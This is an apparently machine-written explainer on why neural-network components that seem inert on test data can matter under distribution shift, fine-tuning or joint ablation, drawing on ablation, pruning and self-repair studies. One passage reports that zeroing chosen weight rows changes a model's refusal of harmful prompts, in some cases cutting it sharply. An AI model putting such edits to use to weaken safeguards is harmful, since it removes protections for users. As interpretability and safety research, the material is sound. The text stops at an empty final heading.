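# Neural network components that look inert on test data but matter elsewhere

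## What it means for part of a neural network to look inert

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using example data. Many networks contain parts that seem to do nothing. When researchers switch off such a part and run the network on a test set, it performs about as well as before. Engineers rely on such results when they delete parts to make a network smaller and cheaper to run. Safety researchers also rely on them when they delete the parts they hold responsible for a dangerous skill and report that the network lost nothing else of value. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023) describes the belief behind much of this practice, that the parts a compression method ranks as insignificant are superfluous. But a test set covers only some of the conditions a network will meet, and in some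 networks, parts that seem to do nothing on the test set matter under other conditions.

### The parts of a network

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A neuron "fires" when its output is clearly above zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones.

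Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer layer contains attention heads, which bring information from other tokens to the current one, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each token separately. Heads and neurons add their results to a list of numbers for that token, called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Some models replace the block of neurons with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. An expert can therefore go unused on most text by design.

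The numbers at a given point in the network, its activations, mix many signals at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, auxiliary network that tries to unmix them. In the general form that Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, it approximates an activation h as

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

where b is a constant, each w is a fixed direction, and only a few of the coefficients z differ from zero on any one input. Each direction is an SAE feature, and some features track a recognizable concept, such as the language of the text. To remove the first feature, a researcher subtracts z₁w₁ from h and leaves everything else alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, caution that such features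 are not a unique way of dividing up a model's activity. A claim that a feature is inert is thus partly a claim about the SAE that produced it.

Weights, neurons, heads, layers, experts and features are all components: parts that someone can remove while leaving the rest of the network in place.

### Removing a component and changing the conditions

Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its output with something uninformative such as zero or an average, to see what changes. Pruning permanently deletes components that a score ranks as unimportant or as responsible for an unwanted behavior. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of new data, usually to adapt it to some task. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills. Developers attempt it by fine-tuning, pruning, or both.

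Distribution shift occurs when a network receives inputs that differ in kind or proportion from those its developers tested it on, such as medical notes instead of news stories. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered to cause a particular failure.

### Inert on a dataset

The loss is a number that scores how bad a network's prediction is. For a language model it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, in units called nats. Write L(x) for the loss of the full network on input x, and L₋c(x) for its loss on the same input with component c ablated. The average ablation effect of c on a dataset D is the expected loss without the component minus the expected loss with it:

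Δ(c, D) = E_D[L₋c(x)] − E_D[L(x)]

The component is inert on D, at tolerance ε, if |Δ(c, D)| ≤ ε. The definition uses the absolute value because a component also has an effect if removing it improves the network. A claim of inertness is incomplete without both a dataset and a tolerance.

A tester also has to choose what to compare the ablated network's predictions with. The formula above would normally use the correct labels. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead uses the full network's own predictions. With labels, removing a component can help on some inputs and hurt on others, so the average effect can be near zero even though many outputs change. With the full network's predictions as the reference, and a loss that measures the distance between two sets of predicted probabilities, every change adds to the loss, so changes can't cancel out. Labels may be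 good enough for an engineer who only wants to preserve accuracy, but they are a poor choice for finding out whether the component does anything.

Even without cancellation, an average can mislead when a component rarely fires. Suppose that a component fires on 1 token in 100,000, and that removing it raises the loss by 4 nats at each of those tokens and has no effect elsewhere. An increase of 4 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 55, so a 90 percent chance falls below 2 percent. Yet the average increase is only 4 × 0.00001 = 0.00004 nats, well below a tolerance of 0.001 nats, so the component passes as inert. If the same component fires on 1 token in 50 in specialized text, and removing it still raises the loss by 4 nats each time, the average increase is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 nats, eighty times the tolerance.

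A small test set may miss a rarely active component's firings entirely. If a component fires on about one token in 100,000 and its firings are independent, a sample of 10,000 tokens has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, in which case the measured effect is exactly zero. A tester would need roughly 300,000 tokens for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one firing, and a single firing in that many tokens would still barely change the average.

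### Four claims that people run together

When someone reports that a component "does nothing", the statement could mean any of the following:

1. Inert on D: the average ablation effect on the reference data is within the tolerance.
2. Inert on another distribution: the average effect is also within the tolerance on some different body of inputs.
3. Inert after further training: the average effect stays within the tolerance once fine-tuning has changed the weights.
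4. Inert on every input in a stated set S: |L₋c(x) − L(x)| ≤ ε for each x in S, and not merely on average.

An ablation test on D measures inertness on D. None of the other claims follows from it.

The rare-token arithmetic already shows that a component can look inert on test data but matter on other distributions, and there is experimental evidence too. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, properly nested, or had unequal numbers and wrong nesting. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy by counting or by checking the nesting. The off-distribution test used strings with equal numbers but wrong nesting, on which the two rules disagree. The researchers ablated the attention patterns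 by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on strings like those in training fell by only 0.6 percent on average. Accuracy on the off-distribution strings changed substantially, falling in networks with one kind of head and rising in networks with another. The effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24).

These are toy networks, and the result does not hold even in all toy networks. In a companion experiment on 79 models that turn statements into questions, ablating the heads of interest left off-distribution behavior essentially unchanged. So components that are inert on D are sometimes inert on other data too, but this cannot be assumed.

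A shift in the data does not always make components matter more. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablating each block of an image model with a control disturbance of matched size. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images, ablating certain early blocks lowered accuracy by up to 4.1 percentage points more than the control did. Under JPEG compression and blur, the control did more harm than ablation for most of the blocks where the two differed significantly.

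Even a component that is inert on every possible input may stop being inert after fine-tuning. Suppose a neuron computes h(x) and contributes v·h(x) to the network's output, with v = 0. Ablating the neuron changes nothing on D or any other input. But training adjusts v in proportion to h(x) times the sensitivity of the loss to the output, and on a new task that product is generally not zero. One training step then moves v away from zero, and the neuron begins to affect the output.

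Yin and colleagues found some evidence that this matters in practice. They deleted the smallest weights of a pretrained language model, fine-tuned it, and compared it with an intact model that had the same fine-tuning. Deleting a modest share of the weights did little harm on easy tasks, but it reduced performance on harder ones, and fine-tuning did not repair the damage. Because the experiment removed weights in bulk and by size, it cannot identify any particular weight as inert beforehand, but it is evidence against treating weights that seem insignificant as unnecessary.

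A component can be inert on average over D without being inert on every input. If D has one million tokens and the tolerance is an average of 0.001 nats per token, the total increase in loss can reach 1,000 nats, which is enough for the loss on 250 tokens to rise by 4 nats each. An attacker who can choose the inputs will look for those 250. Conversely, a component that is inert on every input in S is inert on any distribution drawn from S, as long as the weights stay fixed.

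Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) use an input-by-input definition of this kind in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split weight matrices into simple pieces and call a piece causally unimportant on an input if they can ablate it by any amount, alone or together with other unimportant pieces, without changing the output. Including joint ablations makes the requirement strong, since removing two pieces can change the output even when removing either one alone does not. There are infinitely many partial ablations, so they sample them at random, and they demonstrate the method on toy models. Showing that a component is inert on every input in S is similarly hard. Unless S is small enough to check in full, or the weights allow a proof, a tester can only search for counterexamples, and finding none does not prove the claim.

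### Why a component can look inert

A component may look inert because it is useless, because the condition that triggers it is absent from the test data, because a backup compensates when it is removed, or because a later component suppresses its output. All four cases produce the same near-zero measurement, but deleting the component is safe only in the first.

It is especially hard to tell whether a component is useless or the test data just lacks whatever triggers it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in some layers of a model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired on a large and diverse collection of text. The paper leaves open whether these neurons can never fire or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. Testing on more text could show that a neuron can fire, but could not prove that it never will, because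 its trigger may be rarer still.

If a network can reach an answer through either component A or component B, removing one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that redundant pathways like these can make a feature look dispensable even though the network uses it. Neuroscientists have found the same problem in brains. Hu and colleagues recount an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor-planning area on one side of the brain, the preparatory activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the planning period ended. An experimenter who had silenced only one side at a time might have concluded that neither was needed. In neural networks, the compensation can also be partial, an effect known as self-repair, and its size varies from input to input.

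A later component can suppress an earlier one by subtracting most of what it contributes. Suppose a component adds 1 unit of evidence for the right answer, and a later component responds to that signal by subtracting 0.9. Ablating the earlier component removes both the signal and its cancellation, so the evidence for the right answer falls by only 0.1. Under conditions where the later component stops responding, the full unit reaches the output.

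Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found this sort of opposition in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried about half of the verdict. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 52 pushed against the main signal in proportion to its strength and 16 reinforced it. The researchers had picked components with an evident link to words for truth and falsity, so the ratio is weak evidence about components in general. Each component's contribution followed a straight line, own + γλ, where "own" is a constant, λ is the strength of the main signal (1 in normal operation), and γ is negative for the opposing components. If "own" is close to −γ, the two terms nearly cancel at λ = 1 and the opposing component looks inert. One neuron in Llama-3-8B contributed −0.10 nats in normal operation, and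 its contribution rose to +0.25 when the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal.

Suppression may also fail on its own on unfamiliar inputs. Some of the single-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained judged the mismatched strings by their first symbol alone. These networks cannot have used that shortcut on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the negative examples and they scored at least 99 percent. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the rest of the network suppresses it only on familiar data. Their evidence is indirect but reasonable. Other single-layer networks passed through a similar phase before learning a better rule, and the shortcut survived only in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights.

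Genetics has a precedent on a much larger scale. About 80 percent of yeast genes can be deleted one at a time with no obvious effect in nutrient-rich laboratory medium. In *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) ran 1,144 assays under chemical or environmental stress and found that 97 percent of gene deletions measurably affected growth. In *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023) later pooled 14,495 screens. Virtually every gene had a strong effect in at least one screen, but the median gene had one in only 0.6 percent of them, so a random hundred screens would miss it more often than not. The 97 percent figure can't be used to predict results for neural networks, because evolution tends to discard genes that never help, while training doesn't put equally strong pressure on every weight.

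## Measuring a component's importance on a reference dataset

To measure Δ(c, D), a tester first has to choose what to substitute for the component's output, because later components take that output as an input. This choice can change the component's measured importance severalfold.

### What to put in the component's place

Write A(x) for the component's output on input x, and a for the value that replaces it. The main options are:

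- Zero ablation: a = 0.
- Mean ablation: a = E_D[A(x)], the component's average output on the reference data.
- Resample ablation: a = A(x′), the component's output on another input x′, which the tester draws at random from D.
- Optimal ablation: a = a*, the constant that minimizes E_D[ℓ(M(x, a), M(x))]. Here M(x) is the full network's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and ℓ is the distance between the two.

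Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, is the simplest method. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces its use on attention heads to 2019, when Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. Zero ablation can make a component look important even when its output never changes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input. The output carries no information about the input, but zeroing it may do great damage because training has adjusted the later layers to that 5. Mean ablation replaces the 5 with the same value, so the measured effect is exactly zero.

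Mean ablation gives a misleading measure of importance when the average is a value the component never produces. If a head outputs +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its mean may be 0, which the later layers never received in training. The head's measured importance then includes the effect of giving those layers an unfamiliar input.

Resample ablation uses only values that the component produces, but it inserts false information. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies wholly on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the best the classifier could do is give each label a probability of one half, which would raise its loss by ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the tester inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one and the loss is infinite. Li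 and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from misleading or inconsistent replacement values "spoofing".

Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by replacing a component's output with a*, the constant that gives the lowest expected loss on D. A random replacement that ignores the input has an expected loss equal to a weighted average of the losses from fixed replacements, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. The best constant therefore never does more damage on D than zero, the mean or resampling, and any extra damage from those three is spoofing. Some spoofing may remain, because every available value may carry some misleading information. Optimal ablation also takes more computation, since the tester has to find a* by gradient descent for each component.

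Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 neuron blocks of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". Li and Janson judged the methods against counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This keeps most of the context consistent, but it works only on tasks where someone can construct such sentence pairs.

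| Replacement | Average effect | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, a component with these average effects would be inert under optimal ablation and important under the other three. Optimal ablation provably gives the smallest effects, so the rank correlations are more informative than the effect sizes. Zero ablation ranks the components quite differently from the yardstick.

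In a small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the attention head that appeared most important depended on what replaced each head's output. The aim was to find which head in one layer drives an SAE feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57 percent, but replacing that head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7 percent. Mean ablation had its largest effect on the feature when applied to head 2, raising the activity by 14 percent, although zeroing that head had almost no effect.

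The methods sometimes agree. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first neuron block of GPT-2 small was the most important part for recalling facts under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping. But both results concern the highest-ranked components, whereas a claim of inertness concerns the lowest-ranked ones, where a modest amount of spoofing can move a component's measured effect across the tolerance.

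If an engineer plans to delete a component, the right replacement for its output during testing is whatever the pruned network will have in its place, usually zero. If the component is inert only under mean or optimal ablation, which replace its output with a constant, the engineer has to keep that constant in the pruned network.

The code has to put the replacement value in the right place, whichever value the tester picks. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads, mixes them through a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed a slice of the numbers after the mixing, which removed a small part of every head's output rather than the whole output of one head. On GPT-2 small, the program's results had a correlation of 0.057 with those of a correct ablation,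 and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

### States the network never met in training

Ablation can put a network into a state that no real input produces, and any damage may then come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the component. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple geometric case to show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the center, even though each coordinate is an ordinary value.

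This objection mostly weakens claims that a component matters, because a strange state usually adds damage. A near-zero effect under a crude method like zero ablation is, if anything, stronger evidence that the component is unimportant. Such a result can still mislead in two ways. The strange state may activate another part of the network that plays no role on real inputs but makes up for the loss. Or the replacement may do no harm in the contexts tested but cause harm in others, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioral change. In their toy network, an intervention leaves a value of 0.5 in a unit that is otherwise inactive. The network still gives the intended answer when a separate context signal is below 0.75, but gives a wrong answer above that. Without the intervention, the signal could not cause that wrong answer at any value below 1.

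In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how to detect hidden pathways of this kind. They added units to four language models and set each unit's threshold just above the highest value reached on any test prompt, so none of the units fired on those prompts. Then they altered activations inside the models and checked which alterations produced the expected answer only because the planted units fired. The distance between the altered activation and natural ones did not reliably identify these alterations. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Holding later neurons within their natural ranges and checking whether the model still gave the expected answer worked better, but this became unreliable when the planted pathway used only ordinary values in unusual combinations.

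In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful alterations depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did for one search method on one grammar task. That method searches for alterations that work while avoiding the model's main pathway, so ordinary ablations should have this problem less often.

### Control removals

A tester can also compare the ablation with other removals that disturb the network in a similar way. The simplest control is to remove the same number of components at random. A layer-matched control draws the random components from the same layers as the ablated ones, because damage to early layers often spreads further than damage to late ones.

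Huang ablated one head at a time and averaged the effects over sets of five. One half of the data was used to find the five heads that mattered most for a word-copying task. On the other half, ablating each of these heads raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average. The average rise was typically 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for layer-matched sets. None of the 1,000 random sets had an average rise as large as that of the chosen five.

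Claims that a component is inert need controls just as much. When *Compressed Sensing* removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B, performance fell by less than 3% on seven of eight benchmarks. If removing five heads that a score rates as unimportant has little effect, that is therefore weak evidence for the score, because the same is true of almost any five heads.

Components can matter more to a task than randomly chosen ones without being specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. A circuit is a subset of components said to account for one behavior. Removing a circuit of heads and neuron blocks usually hurt its task more than removing the same number and type of random components. But with one of the two extraction methods, removing another task's circuit hurt almost as much. The average difference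 was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

The most direct test of an importance score is to remove the components it ranks lowest, separately remove those it ranks highest, and compare the damage. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithfulness to Refusal* for seven scores on five language models. The components they removed were rows of weight matrices, where each row produces one output number. They measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, with higher perplexity meaning more damage.

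In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, researchers zeroed the 30 percent of rows that each score ranked lowest. When average activation determined the ranking, perplexity rose to 139,874, which is worse than guessing evenly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. With Wanda, a popular pruning score based on the sizes of weights and their inputs, it reached 360,083. Two scores that trace the network's output back to the rows that produced it did far better. Perplexity was 830 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), 98 with integrated gradients (IG), and 66 with a ranking that combined the two. Removing the highest-ranked rows ruined the model's performance whichever score chose them.

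A stable ranking is not evidence that the low-ranked components are dispensable, because the two worst importance scores were also the most reproducible. Wanda's ranking from 8 text samples had a correlation of 0.9998 with its ranking from 128 samples, compared with 0.913 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

A layer-matched control that zeroed random rows in the layers IG favored gave a perplexity of 1,301, so IG's choice of rows within layers clearly helped. The same control for LRP gave 459, which is better than LRP's own 830. On this model, LRP seems to have found the right layers but chosen rows within them less well than random selection did.

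Eswar and colleagues then used the scores to look for rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests. They compared 64 harmful prompts with matched harmless ones, scored each row by how much it promoted compliance with the harmful prompts in particular, and zeroed the top-scoring rows. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the tracing scores raised refusal of prompts about hate and crime to between 82 and 95 percent, while the model refused at most 8 percent of the harmless ones. Rows chosen by average activation had the opposite effect, cutting refusal of hateful prompts from 49 to 12 percent. The layer-matched control for LRP gave these results:

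| Type of request | Share of rows zeroed | Refused, with rows chosen by LRP | Refused, with random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

Which rows are chosen clearly matters here. The medical and legal results are weaker evidence than they appear, because zeroing 10 percent of rows also destroyed much of the model's general ability, and its GSM8K score fell to about zero. Even the edits for hate and crime lowered the GSM8K score by 22 to 34 percentage points.

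Eswar and colleagues argue that such comparisons answer the off-distribution objection, since both removals cause the same general disruption and subtracting one effect from the other cancels it. This is only partly convincing, because high-ranked rows may have larger outputs, and zeroing them would then push later layers further from their usual states. A control of matched size, like the one in the MambaVision study, would address this.

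The audit also shows why a low rank is weak evidence that a component is inert. The top 1 percent of rows under layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and under integrated gradients (IG) overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, yet removing either set produced refusals. A row can therefore fall outside one method's top 1 percent and still belong to a set whose removal causes refusals. Removing components one at a time can also miss a component's role if others can take over for it.

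### What to score

When importance is measured by the drop in accuracy, every component can look inert. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its score. It scored 99.5 percent on the copying task, where an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer, which is the negative of the loss, can show damage in both cases.

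Averaging even a well-chosen loss can hide a component's effects, because increases on some inputs cancel decreases on others. Suppose that removing a component raises the loss by 2 nats on 10 inputs out of 1,000 and lowers it by 0.02 nats on the other 990. The total change is 20 − 19.8 = 0.2 nats, or 0.0002 per input, so a test with a tolerance of 0.001 would classify the component as unimportant. The mean absolute change is 39.8/1,000 = 0.0398 nats per input, about 200 times as large.

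Li and Janson point out that a network may trade some performance on the reference dataset D for better performance on other inputs. A component that helps on those inputs could then look useless or even harmful on D. Scoring against the full network's own predictions would reveal the change in predictions when the component is removed.

Li and Subramani's results suggest that many neurons are important for only a few inputs. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10 percent of neurons with the highest estimated importance. Neurons listed for at least half of the examples made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's list. Most neurons that matter for one example are therefore missing from most other examples' lists, and averaging dilutes their effects.

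A tester should therefore report more than the average effect. In the average absolute effect, positive and negative effects can't cancel out. The share of inputs above the tolerance shows how widespread the damage is, and a high percentile shows how severe it is. The tester should also list the worst inputs in full, since they may have something in common, such as a language or a file format. The worst effect in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst possible effect, and finding worse cases takes a deliberate search.

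### How many inputs are enough

Suppose a component never fires on n independent inputs from D, and let p be the unknown share of inputs in D on which it does fire. The chance of seeing no firings is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5 percent satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a component fires on none of n randomly sampled inputs, the 95 percent upper bound on its firing rate p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln(0.05) is close to −3. With 10,000 inputs and no firings, the upper bound is 0.03 percent. If the network then answers 100 million queries of the same kind, the component may fire on as many as 30,000 of them. The rule works for any yes-or-no event, such as whether ablating the component raises the loss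 by more than 1 nat.

The formula requires independent inputs, so it should count passages rather than tokens, since neighboring tokens in a document are related. Eswar and colleagues computed importance from 128 passages of up to 128 tokens each. The sample size is therefore 128, even though the passages contain up to 16,384 tokens, and a row that never mattered in the sample could still matter in about 2.3 percent of passages. Testing many components at once weakens the bound further. To have 95 percent confidence that the bounds for 10,000 silent components all hold, each component's bound may fail with a probability of only 0.05/10,000, which raises the 3 in the formula to 12.2.

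The bound also no longer holds once the distribution changes, because p describes only D. Suppose that 0.01 percent of the inputs in D are in Welsh, and that a component fires on every Welsh input and on no others. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no Welsh. If it contains none, the tester will report a bound of 0.03 percent, which is correct for D. But in a service where every query is in Welsh, the component fires every time. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as it was in D, the bound becomes 3k/n. Here k and n are both 10,000, so the bound is 300 percent, which is uninformative because a component can't fire on more than 100 percent of inputs.

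A component may also keep firing on new inputs while its effect changes. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a five-stage procedure for studying features: design the test, extract the features, ablate them, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and try the features as monitors. Munigety ran it on GPT-2 small with the same kind of sentence about two people and a gift, and trained an SAE that yielded features for particular names. Ablating fifteen of these features together left the model correct on 98.4 percent of prompts, but its average margin for the right name fell from 3.71 to 3.33 logits (the raw scores the model turns into probabilities).

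Munigety then reworded the prompts, using the frame "After … arrived at the …, it was … who handed a … to". The ten tested features still fired strongly for their names, with average activations of 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 before. But the average effect of ablating one of them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, and for the name Sid it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The model's overall margin shrank much less, from 3.73 to 3.22, so a general loss of confidence does not explain the change. The experiment used one small model and an SAE trained on a single sentence pattern, and it does not establish why the effect weakened.

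Munigety also tested eight names that were not in the SAE's training data. For each name, the feature that responded most strongly was not one of the ten but one of three others, none of which had stood out on the original names.

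## Looking for backups that act only when another component is removed

Most of the tests so far ablate one component and leave the rest of the network intact. A backup component can look inert in all of these tests because it has little effect until another component is removed. A tester has to remove several components together to find it.

### The indirect object task

The best-studied backups help GPT-2 small with the name-completion task from Li and Janson's comparison, in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others steer attention away from the repeated name. Three heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

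When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent. They searched for heads that now affected the output directly and labeled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like the name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two favor the repeated name.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the logit margin to measure how the two groups depend on each other. This margin is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and it averages 2.57 in the intact model.

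| Heads removed | Single-head effects added up | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect roughly equals the sum. Removing an average backup alone lowers the margin by less than 0.05, under 2 percent of the total, and many testers would call such a head inert. Removing all eight backups lowers the margin by only 0.30. An engineer could prune them and see little change, but the model would then lose much more of its ability if a later edit disabled the name movers.

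### Where self-repair comes from

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They ablated whole attention layers while the model recalled facts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Later neuron blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

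Self-repair also occurs outside such narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models on ordinary pretraining text. They compared how much the correct token's logit changed with the head's direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to that logit. If the direct effect is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

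On average the repair was incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the removed head, so the prediction improved. Because repair is incomplete on average, testers will usually still see some effect when they remove a very important head, but the effect of removing a moderately important one may fall below their tolerance.

Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. One is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor falls to a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the correct token's logit is

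(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.50. The 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the drop, even though no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this figure as rough.

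The other cause is that later "erasure neurons" normally cancel part of a head's signal, and they stop doing so when the head is removed. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where repair was strongest for one head in Pythia-160M and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron was among the ten on more than 16 percent of those tokens, so a tester can't assume that each head has a fixed set of backups.

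### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of components that the tester already knows to be important. It ranks the remaining components by how much more they matter once S is removed. In the indirect object task, S is the three name movers and the candidates are the other 141 heads. The procedure is:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits, z₀.
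2. Ablate a candidate u alone, record the logits z(u), and compute the change δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Restore u, ablate S, and record z(S).
4. Ablate S and u together, record z(S, u), and compute δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S, u).
5. Compute the score, size of δ(u | S) minus size of δ(u), and repeat for every candidate.

The "size" of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability under the intact model. This is then averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit has size zero, as it should, because it doesn't change the probabilities. Calculating the size doesn't require knowing the correct answers to the prompts. Subtracting the size of δ(u) keeps heads that were already important from dominating the ranking.

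Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can be unable to tell a backup from a useless part. Consider a network with two candidates, b and n, whose activations both equal 1. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it is removed. The network's output contains a useful signal of strength

q + (1 − q) × b.

The other candidate, n, does not appear in the formula. In the intact network q is 1, so the strength is 1 whatever the value of b, and ablating either b or n changes nothing. Both gradients are also zero, since the derivative with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. Any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network must rate b and n the same. If S works on every input, more test data will not separate them. But after S is removed, the strength equals b, so ablating b destroys the signal while ablating n still does nothing.

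A second result concerns interactions. The interaction between u and one member s of S is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

I(u, s) = δ(u, s) − δ(u) − δ(s).

The interaction of a larger group is what remains after also subtracting the interactions within its smaller subgroups. Any joint effect is therefore a sum of single effects and interactions. Since δ(u | S) is the joint effect of S and u minus the joint effect of S, every term that does not involve u cancels. This leaves

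δ(u | S) − δ(u) = the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of S.

With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three for pairs, three for groups of three, and one for all four heads. The method measures only their total. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a score of zero does not prove that u and S are independent.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a related result for tests that replace components' outputs with their outputs on another prompt. The effect of replacing a group equals the sum of its members' separate effects plus an interaction term for every subgroup of two or more. Even perfect measurements of single components therefore may not predict the effect of removing them together.

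### How well the method finds backups

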